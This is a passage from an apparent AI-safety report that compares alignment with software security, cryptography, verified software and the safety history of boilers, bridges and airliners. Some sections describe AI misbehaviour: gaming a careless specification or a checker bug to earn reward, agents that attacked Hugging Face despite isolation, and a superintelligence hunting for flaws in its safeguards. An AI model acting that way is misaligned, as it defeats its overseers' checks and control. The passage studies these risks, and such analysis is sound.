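The later Firefox figures fit part of this pattern. Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026) reports that Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes between February and late October as in the same months of 2025. That implies very roughly 120 to 220 fixes a month after April, well below the peak but far above the old rate. Firefox 159, released at the end of October, still had 167 fixes, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, OpenAI said that its newer model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

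Overlap between independent searches would be more informative than any of these counts. If one team finds 200 flaws and another finds 100, and 50 of those are also on the first team's list, the first team has probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is around 400. If only five match, the total is around 4,000. This estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for both teams to find, which is likely if they use similar AI models.

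### Preventing flaws instead of finding them

Google's Android team has worked to reduce the rate at which new code adds flaws. Many of the worst flaws in software are errors in how a program handles its memory. C and C++ leave memory handling largely to the programmer, while Rust, a newer language, checks most of it automatically before the program can run.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 these flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Android's team did this mostly by writing new code in Rust and leaving much of the old code alone.

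Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, against 0.2 for its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which the team caught before release. Given such a small count, the expected number could be as high as about 4.7 at 95% confidence, or nearly one per million lines, which is still about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. A bigger worry is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws, but closing the gap would take a lot of undiscovered ones.

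Switching to Rust didn't slow the programmers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and the team had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

Mozilla had a similar success on a smaller scale with Firefox. After researchers reported several ways to escape the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) that all relied on one feature of its design, Mozilla changed the design instead of repairing each case. In 2026 Mozilla saw in its logs that AI models had tried that route many times and failed. But each such measure prevents only one class of flaw. Rust doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a password, and Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

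### The race to patch

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can repair it and get the repair to users. Schneier thinks the new models favour defenders if they can do both. That is hard because a published fix draws attention to the flaw, which remains in every copy that hasn't been updated. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that a weaker model, GLM 5.3, can exploit some flaws that stronger models found and Mozilla has already fixed. Mozilla has moved to weekly updates and plans to stagger repairs to different layers of the browser, so that users who update late don't have known flaws in two layers at once.

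Recent flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, show how close the race between fixing flaws and exploiting them can be. In October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two serious flaws that could let an attacker run code on someone else's server. By October 28, Security NEXT had reported that US authorities had confirmed attacks. It also reported that signs of the problem had appeared in 2024, that fixing it had proved difficult, and that there was confusion before the flaws became public.

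### Ciphers under public attack

A cipher is far smaller than a browser. Its whole design fits in a short mathematical document, which designers normally publish, and they invite others to break the cipher. They measure its strength in bits. An attack that needs 2ⁿ steps leaves n bits of security, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work.

New designs often fail this test. In 2016 NIST, the US standards body, invited proposals for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and accepted 69 into the first round. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted how many had since failed.

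| Group | Known to be broken |
|---|---|
| All 69 submissions | 48% |
| Those still unbroken at the end of round one | 25% |
| Those NIST selected for round two | 36% |

The first two percentages imply that about 21 designs were broken during the first round and another 12 afterwards. Oddly, the designs NIST's experts picked were broken more often than the survivors as a whole. Bernstein suggests that attackers paid more attention to those designs, since breaking a likely standard matters more than breaking a design nobody will use. If so, more than 25% of the survivors are weak.

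One result from 2026 supports this explanation. Bernstein's table lists KINDI, a scheme that NIST didn't select, as unbroken. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that an AI model has since found an error in KINDI's published security proof and produced a working attack. Selection may also have favoured weaker designs directly, because NIST wanted fast, compact schemes and designers can often make a scheme faster by reducing its safety margin. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

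Serious weaknesses can also be found after a scheme has passed several rounds. SIKE reached the fourth round of NIST's process before two researchers broke it completely in 2022. HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had been in the third round for about two months when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in its mathematics. For one version, the estimated number of steps needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. Nobody can carry out that many steps, and nobody was relying on HAWK yet, but it is much weaker than its designers had calculated.

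The best counterexample is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST adopted in 2001 after an open competition. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version with a 128-bit key. Researchers measure its security margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In 2026, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, working with Mythos Preview, improved on the best seven-round attack, which dated from 2013. They cut the computing time from 2⁹⁹ steps to about 2⁹⁰, which led to headlines about an attack hundreds of times faster. But that attack needs the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, far more data than anyone has ever stored. A version that balances time against data improves on the 2013 attack by only 2.7 bits, or a factor of about six. Against all ten rounds, the best known attack is still only about four times faster than trying every key.

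RSA, a public-key system from 1977, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999 and a 768-bit one in 2009. RSA has lasted because its users could see how quickly attacks were improving and move to longer keys before attackers could break the ones in use. NIST, for example, told US agencies to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013.

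Even a sound cipher can fail in use if the software that implements it has flaws. Bernstein points out in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) that most software libraries for ML-KEM, the encryption scheme NIST chose as a standard, have needed security patches for the same kind of flaw. He also notes that attacks on the family of designs behind ML-KEM keep improving by a few bits at a time. In 2010 researchers estimated that one size of these designs had about 150 bits of security, but later attacks weakened it so much that designers now use far larger sizes. He therefore wants to keep an older, well-tested system running alongside the new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

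### Why flawed systems still serve

These records exaggerate failure in some ways. The CVE database lists only failures, not the total number of systems, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The NIST figures do include the total number of designs, but these were new designs submitted to be attacked, and most users never relied on any of them. Judging ciphers by AES would be just as misleading, because people remember AES for having lasted.

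The records also understate failure because they leave out flaws nobody has found. Help Net Security adds that people now use AI to write many small, short-lived programs whose flaws never reach any database.

The most important distinction is between having a flaw and being harmed by it. Hundreds of millions of people used Firefox while it contained those hundreds of bugs. Mozilla says one serious bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. It also rates bugs as serious without checking whether an attack would work in practice. Help Net Security reports that only a small share of the flaws published in 2026 needed urgent action, and that this share stayed steady as the total rose sharply. Most flaws do little damage because few people have the skill and motive to use them, and victims can usually recover.

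In the invented forecast at the start of this report, software under attack had a 95% chance of failing badly. That figure is reasonable or even low for a large program if failure means containing an exploitable flaw, but far too high if it means a disaster for the users. Anyone who uses computer security as a reference class for alignment has to choose between these definitions, and the choice depends on what a misaligned AI could do with a single flaw.

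### Patching or a standing test

If alignment resembles computer security, developers would have to keep patching chatbots against outside attacks, as they do with ordinary software. The record of software security suggests that this can continue for decades without either side winning, and that developers gain more by removing the cause of a whole class of faults, as Android's engineers did, than by fixing each fault as it appears. Android's engineers could do so because they knew exactly which programming errors caused memory flaws, whereas AI developers rarely know so precisely which part of a model's training caused a bad behaviour.

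Repeated patching offers much less protection against a superintelligence that works against its own safeguards. The PHP developers could repair their software because its flaws didn't give attackers control over the people writing the fix. If one undetected flaw could lead to an unrecoverable failure, the relevant question is whether a system has any exploitable flaw, and large programs nearly always do. Whether training would produce an AI that looks for such flaws is still an open question.

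Cryptography suggests that AI developers could instead fix a design, let anyone attack it for years, and rely on it only if it held. Researchers found flaws in SIKE and HAWK this way during NIST's competitions, before either became a standard. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so no model would face attack for long. Cryptographers also agree on what counts as breaking a cipher, so they can measure how close attackers have come and choose a safety margin to match. The best attacks on AES, for example, break seven of its ten rounds. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of how far a model is from failing.

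A standing test is also only as good as the people and machines doing the attacking. HAWK had been open to public attack for about three years, and NIST had asked researchers to look harder at the part of its mathematics that turned out to be weak, but only a stronger attacker found the problem. The same attacker barely weakened AES, because its designers had left a wide security margin a quarter of a century earlier.

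## How close safety-critical software comes to having no bugs

Software also fails when nobody is attacking it, because programmers make mistakes. Engineers often measure these by defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. yegor256's *Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004), which puts the industry average at about 1 to 25 per thousand lines of delivered code. Microsoft, according to McConnell, found 10 to 20 during its own testing and had 0.5 left in released products. Slides from Colorado State University (2025) give these typical values:

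| Software | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| At the start of testing | 16 |
| On release | 2 |
| On release, after very thorough testing | 0.33 |
| Space Shuttle flight software | 0.1 |

### The Shuttle's flight software

The Space Shuttle's software throttled the engines, released the booster rockets and steered the craft into orbit. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 2007) describes the team behind it in the mid-1990s. The last three versions of the 420,000-line program had one known error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. A commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. The work took 260 people and cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line a year.

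One error in 420,000 lines is 0.002 per thousand, far below the 0.1 in the table, probably because the higher figure counts only new work. AgileConnection reports an average of just under 0.1 defects per thousand lines of *modified* code over five years. Most of each version was old code that the team had already been checking for years, so the higher figure better shows how often a new mistake got through.

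About a third of the work came before anyone wrote code. NASA and its contractor agreed in writing on exactly what each change should do, and programmers changed nothing without such a document. Adding satellite navigation affected 6,366 lines of code, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages. One group then wrote the code, and a separate group with its own managers tried to find flaws in it. Together they caught 85% of errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before delivery. The team also used a record of every error from almost 20 years to predict how many a new version should contain, and kept looking if they found fewer.

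The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) lists four steps that the team took after finding a fault:

1. Remove it.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the process that let it through.
4. Search the rest of the program for similar faults.

Searching the rest of the code for similar errors could matter more than fixing the original one. In one version of the software used for training, a rounding error made the Shuttle's robotic arm stop when its wrist had turned almost full circle. The team looked for other calculations of the same kind and found eight. Seven were harmless, but the eighth helped point the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical time.

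*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), an account from inside the project, reports that the software Fishman calls "bug-free" still contained more than 300 errors when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software. Those errors were discovered over the next 25 years. If the software was already about 420,000 lines long, that is 0.7 errors per thousand lines, more than the table gives for very thoroughly tested software. Between 1981 and the end of the Shuttle programme, the team released 17 code errors of the most serious class, the kind that could destroy the vehicle. None of them showed up in flight, and Orr calculates that 11 never put a crew at risk.

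In 1981, astronauts preparing for the Shuttle's second flight ran into one of the 17 faults in a simulator. They were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. The four could cover for each other if one broke down, but they ran identical software, so the same fault stopped them all. A fifth computer with different software took over. The computers froze only if a third engine failed about a second after the second one, which is why nobody had seen the fault before, even though the Shuttle had already flown once with it.

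NASA later estimated the chance of losing the crew to a software error during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for one of the last. The overall risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90 between those flights, so software accounted for only about 2% of the risk both times. The software was very good by the standards of a spacecraft, but a passenger aircraft makes far more flights, so its controls have to be much more reliable.

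### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

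Butler and Finelli's own example is stricter, allowing one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that only just met this standard would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to about 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examined an experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a curve to the results, in which the nth bug causes a failure with probability

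p = e^(0.236 − 1.415n)

on each input. Each bug is therefore about four times rarer than the one before. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, meeting the standard would mean removing 23 bugs. The 23rd would show itself about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take roughly 340,000 years. The better a program gets, the longer its testers have to wait for the next useful failure.

Safety engineers generally accept this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The National Research Council says that, for the same reason, NASA could not rely on testing and repair alone and needed statistical evidence that its way of working produced software of a known quality.

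AI developers have one advantage, because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But those hours count as evidence only if somebody would notice a failure, and if the copies encounter the conditions that matter.

### Proving a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The proof can cover every input the program might receive, including those that testers would never reach. A well-known example of a verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls how other programs use the machine.

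The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years.

Researchers proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as their specification describes. According to *seL4*, the paper that presented the proof, this means the kernel will never crash or perform an unsafe operation. The guarantee assumes that the hardware, the assembly code, and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) are correct.

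Attempting a proof also helps find bugs, because the proof fails wherever the code doesn't do what the specification requires. According to 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre that ran the project, testing found 16 bugs. The verification work then found another 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The 160 in the C code alone come to about 21 per thousand verified lines, so the programmers had been making mistakes at an ordinary rate, and the code's reliability came from the proof.

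The effort was large but may not be prohibitive. Of the 25 person-years, 12 went into verifying the kernel and 10 into general tools and theory that later projects could reuse. At 12 person-years per 7,500 lines, verifying a program as large as the Shuttle's would take about 670 person-years, less than three years' work for the Shuttle team. This estimate is probably too low, since a larger program has more parts that interact.

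Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, independently tested how well such proofs hold up. They generated random C programs and translated each one with several compilers. If the translated versions gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced faulty code without warning.

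One of those compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for most of its work. Yang and colleagues found six errors in a part that the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because CompCert's formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Every other compiler they tested had errors of a kind that they did not find in CompCert's verified core. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the program, and about six years of computer time spent testing the 2011 development version turned up no case where it produced faulty code.

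Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| The tools used for verification | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |
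| The verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols. One of the systems, Chapar, assumed that the network would deliver every message, but sent messages by a method that can lose some. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from users. In another system, a bug in the tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

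These results are a strong argument for proof, even though each verified system had bugs. The bugs were in a few hundred lines where the proof relied on assumptions, so testers knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test those places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The seL4 project still tests its kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

### Correct software, wrong specification

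A proof that software meets its specification can't help if the specification is wrong. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines. The lander crashed, although its legs and software had both met their requirements.

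The Boeing 737 MAX is a deadlier example. Boeing gave the aircraft software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software acted on only one at a time. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. Both aircraft could still have crashed even if Boeing had proved that the code met its specification.

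Leveson argues that such accidents are now as likely as accidents caused by a broken part. Engineers traditionally estimate a system's safety from the reliability of its components, but a system can be dangerous even when every component works perfectly. In another of her cases, a Navy pilot followed a plan to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. The software calculated that an antenna blocked the dummy's path, so it launched a live missile from a better position instead.

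### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, and proofs about programs take much the same skill. This could greatly reduce the human labor needed for verification. About 22 of seL4's 25 person-years went into proofs and the tools for them. If an AI had done that work, people would still have had to spend about three person-years on design, coding and testing, and to decide what to do when the proof exposed a design fault.

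Developers wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. The checker also makes proofs a good training task, since the AI can fail thousands of times without doing any harm.

The AI might still earn its reward by satisfying a careless specification. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work and risk lies in the specification. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, warns that formal specifications are rarely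 complete. An AI could also exploit a bug in the checker, like the one Fonseca and colleagues found.

### A specification for alignment

Nobody has a specification for an AI system that does what its developers or users intend. A compiler is easier to specify because the translated program must behave like the original, and both languages have rules that define what a program means. The Shuttle software's specification took 40,000 pages, although the software had one customer and flew one type of vehicle. A general AI system has to handle requests and situations nobody listed in advance, and what people intend often depends on things they haven't said.

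The Shuttle team could also trace an error to a line of code and see who had changed it and why, whereas a trained neural network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Leveson would ban AI from nuclear command systems because she thinks nobody can show it to be trustworthy now or in the foreseeable future. She also rejects the idea that engineers must build a safety-critical system before they can work out what it should do. AI developers mostly do build first, and the view that alignment is ordinary engineering depends on that approach.

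One proposal tries to get the benefits of proof without a specification of everything people want. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called it "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
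3. A verifier proves that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that they won't.

For example, an AI might plan how to route electricity through a power grid. The world model would describe the grid, and the specification would require that no cable carry more current than it can bear. Operators would use a plan only if the verifier approved it. They wouldn't need to know the AI's goals, because a plan that overloaded a cable would fail the check regardless of why the AI proposed it.

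Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model for most of what people want from AI. Engineers understand cables well, but no comparable model predicts how a new drug will affect a patient or how voters will respond to a message. Verified software supports this objection. CompCert's model of a processor omitted one of the processor's limits, and Chapar's programmers were wrong about the network, even though people had designed and documented both the processor and the network. A model of a hospital or an economy would probably contain many more such mistakes, and a superintelligence working against its safeguards could search for them.

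Supporters can reply that the proposal doesn't have to cover everything at once. A world model can allow for uncertainty, and people can read it, criticise it and compare it with experiments, which they can't yet do with a neural network's goals. If Fonseca and colleagues' results carry over, the verifier would at least confine most of the remaining errors to the model and the specification. This is an advantage for narrow tasks such as running a grid, but not for alignment research or running a company, where no one can say precisely which outcomes are acceptable.

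Proof may be more useful for containing an AI than for aligning it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation, which is much easier to specify than good intentions. Engineers can state exactly which memory a program may read and which machines it may contact, and seL4 shows that they can prove such properties of real code. But developers want to give an AI access to email, money and other companies' systems because that makes it useful. A proof that the AI stays within its permissions doesn't limit how it uses that access.

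## How boilers, bridges and aircraft became safe

Engineers made most dangerous machines safe through trial and error rather than proof. They built the machines, people died, and designers and lawmakers slowly learned what to change. People who hold the ordinary-engineering view expect alignment to go roughly the same way, though they hope for far fewer deaths. Boilers, bridges and airliners became much safer this way, but in some cases it took a long time, and it depended on conditions that AI may not meet.

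### A century of exploding boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt considered the risk of explosion unacceptable. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson describes what followed in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a paper from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

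Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because engineers didn't understand what went on inside a boiler and had assumed that operators would be careful, even though owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

Lawmakers were also slow to act. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections after an 1817 inquiry, but nothing came of it. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a US bill, said that he had travelled widely by steamboat without an accident, and that he always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. A hundred safe trips would have ruled out only accident risks above about 3% per trip, by the rule of three.

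In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers experimented from 1831 to 1836, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The experiments disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and engineers remained confused about the causes. The findings reached a wide audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long abstracts of the old one.

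Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, worked out how dangerous steamboats on the western rivers were for each mile that a passenger or crew member travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.8 | 11 |
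| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

Most of the fall in the risk of explosions came before any effective law. Langlois and colleagues credit many small improvements by craftsmen and changes in how owners ran their boats. The risk per mile fell by nearly three-quarters, but travel grew so much that explosions killed about 256 people in 1850, up from about 30 in 1825.

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit, the law didn't say what to look for, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect. The second law, in 1852, worked much better. Federal inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Over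 the next eight years, explosions occurred at a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. Better equipment that had spread just before the law, such as pumps that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped, may explain part of the drop. But when Langlois and colleagues tested 1848, 1850, 1854 and 1856 as the year the trend changed, none fitted as well as 1852.

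The 1852 law didn't cover factories or locomotives. Some factory owners turned to insurers, who inspected boilers before covering them. The Hartford company, the first American boiler insurer, opened in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed an estimated 1,500 to 1,900 people, according to ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reports that inspection took about half of the premiums. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous.

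But owners didn't have to buy insurance. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, counted 170 American explosions and 259 deaths in the previous year. In 1905 Britain, which enforced high standards, had 14 deaths from boiler explosions, while the United States had 383. In March of that year, a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, put an old reserve boiler back into use, although the chief engineer didn't trust it. The boiler exploded and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then set up a board to write boiler rules, and in 1915 the engineering society ASME published a 114-page national code, which states gradually made law. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005.

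The first law that clearly worked therefore came 52 years after Watt's patent ended, and a national code came after 115 years. Missing science explains only part of the delay, because the British committee had recommended inspections in 1817 and the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments by 1836. Alignment could suffer a similar delay if competition discourages developers from using precautions they already know about. Unlike a boiler maker, however, a company that runs its own model can replace every copy of it in a day.

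Leveson wrote the paper as a warning about software. One of her examples is a method used in airliners, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. Engineers had borrowed it from hardware, where parts wear out at random, and assumed that the teams would make different mistakes, but experiments cast doubt on that. Bowman's plan to catch misaligned models with half a dozen separate checks depends on the same assumption. Leveson also thinks software differs from steam because computers control systems where "even a few accidents may be disastrous". She considers trial and error a very slow way to learn, and wants designers to keep such systems simple until the science catches up.

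### Bridges every thirty years

Bridge builders had much better theory than boiler makers, but some of their bridges still collapsed. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that the most serious failures of large metal bridges had occurred about 30 years apart. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian of engineering, summarizes their argument in American Scientist (2004).

| Bridge | Year | Gap in years | What went wrong |
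|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | | Long cast-iron girders broke |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 | Bracing failed in a storm |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 | A record span collapsed during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | 33 | Wind shook a slender deck apart |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 | Steel box girders collapsed during construction |

Sibly and Walker blamed the collapses on earlier successes. When a new type of bridge works, engineers use the same method to build longer and lighter ones, and after a while they forget what the method assumed. Eventually someone extends the design so far that an effect too small to matter in earlier bridges destroys the new one. Sibly and Walker speculated that the 30-year gap might be the time it takes for one generation of engineers to replace another, but admitted it could be a coincidence.

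The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this explanation well. In the 19th century, John Roebling studied how wind had destroyed earlier suspension bridges, and he added diagonal cables to his own to stop them moving. Later designers thought these cables were redundant and left them out, and they also made their bridges narrower and shallower. In the late 1930s, several new bridges began to move unexpectedly. Engineers tied them down with extra cables, but didn't understand the motion well enough to agree on where the cables should go. Then a wind of 42 miles per hour brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because its designers had not considered aerodynamics.

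The Dee bridge also fits the pattern. Its inspector disliked the design but approved it, and he more or less admitted that he did so because similar bridges seemed to be working. The Tay bridge fits poorly, because none of its spans was longer than spans engineers had already built. Its designer assumed a wind force that may have been only a fifth of the actual force, and the president of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

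The evidence for the 30-year cycle is much weaker than the evidence for the explanation. Many other bridges also collapsed, so four gaps of between 28 and 33 years are less surprising than they look. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 serious collapses happen at random over 150 years. Starting from any one of them, the chance of another between 28 and 33 years later is about 55%. The chance of four such gaps in a row is about 9%, and several of the 20 could serve as the starting point. Someone choosing which collapses to count would therefore have a fair chance of finding a sequence like this even if no cycle existed.

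The cycle has also done badly as a forecast. In 1993 Petroski speculated that a major failure was due around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. No cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004. Petroski then suggested that new footbridges in Paris and London had fulfilled the prediction. They had swayed so badly that they had to close within days of opening, but neither fell. Discover instead proposed that a collapse in 2007 had fulfilled it, seven years late. If a swaying footbridge and a late collapse both count, the forecast would have been hard to get wrong. Petroski expects the next test around 2030.

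### How airliners improved

Airliners became safe much faster than boilers, partly because investigators learned a great deal from each crash. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes to address possible causes, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people.

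Investigators at Farnborough in England put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin, as happens in flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the ones it had actually made, the cabin split from the corner of a window. Repeated stretching had cracked the metal, a process called fatigue. Wreckage that the navy had raised from the seabed showed the same kind of failure.

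De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test cabin had survived more than 15,000 cycles. The two aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier pumped the test cabin to about twice its normal pressure to check its strength, which happened to make the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue. De Havilland had tested in good faith but got the wrong answer because the test cabin differed from the production aircraft in a way nobody had thought about. The first round of repairs then failed because engineers were still guessing at the cause.

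People in aviation also learned from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US regulator set one up and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not be reporting their mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty.

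Type certification turns such lessons into rules. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new design, the manufacturer has to show a regulator, through analysis and tests, that the design meets written requirements. Every aircraft must then match the approved design, and significant changes need new approval. After an accident, the regulator can add a requirement for future designs and order repairs to aircraft already flying. The process can fail when the manufacturer describes its changes inaccurately or incompletely, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

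These figures for commercial jets come mostly from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) and from the Flight Safety Foundation, which reports earlier Boeing data:

| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 1959 | More than 35 |
| 1969 | Under 5 |
| 1959–2005, average | About 1 |
| 2006–2015 | 0.29 |
| 2016–2025 | About 0.12 |

The 1959–2005 average is a rough calculation from Boeing's totals, and the last figure applies the 60% fall Boeing reports between the two most recent decades. For 2025 alone, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights (three in 35.2 million). Both companies leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Including it would raise the Airbus figure to 0.11.

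Newer designs account for much of the improvement. For every million flights, jets that airlines have retired, including the Comet, had about three fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft, compared with 0.08 for the 737 models introduced in the late 1990s.

The industry achieved this record by learning from accidents, 645 of which have been fatal since 1959, killing more than 30,000 people on board. Only 31 of the fatal accidents happened in the last decade, which also had 275 accidents that killed nobody. As an industry gets safer, it has fewer disasters to learn from and depends more on people reporting smaller accidents.

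### Conditions for learning from failure

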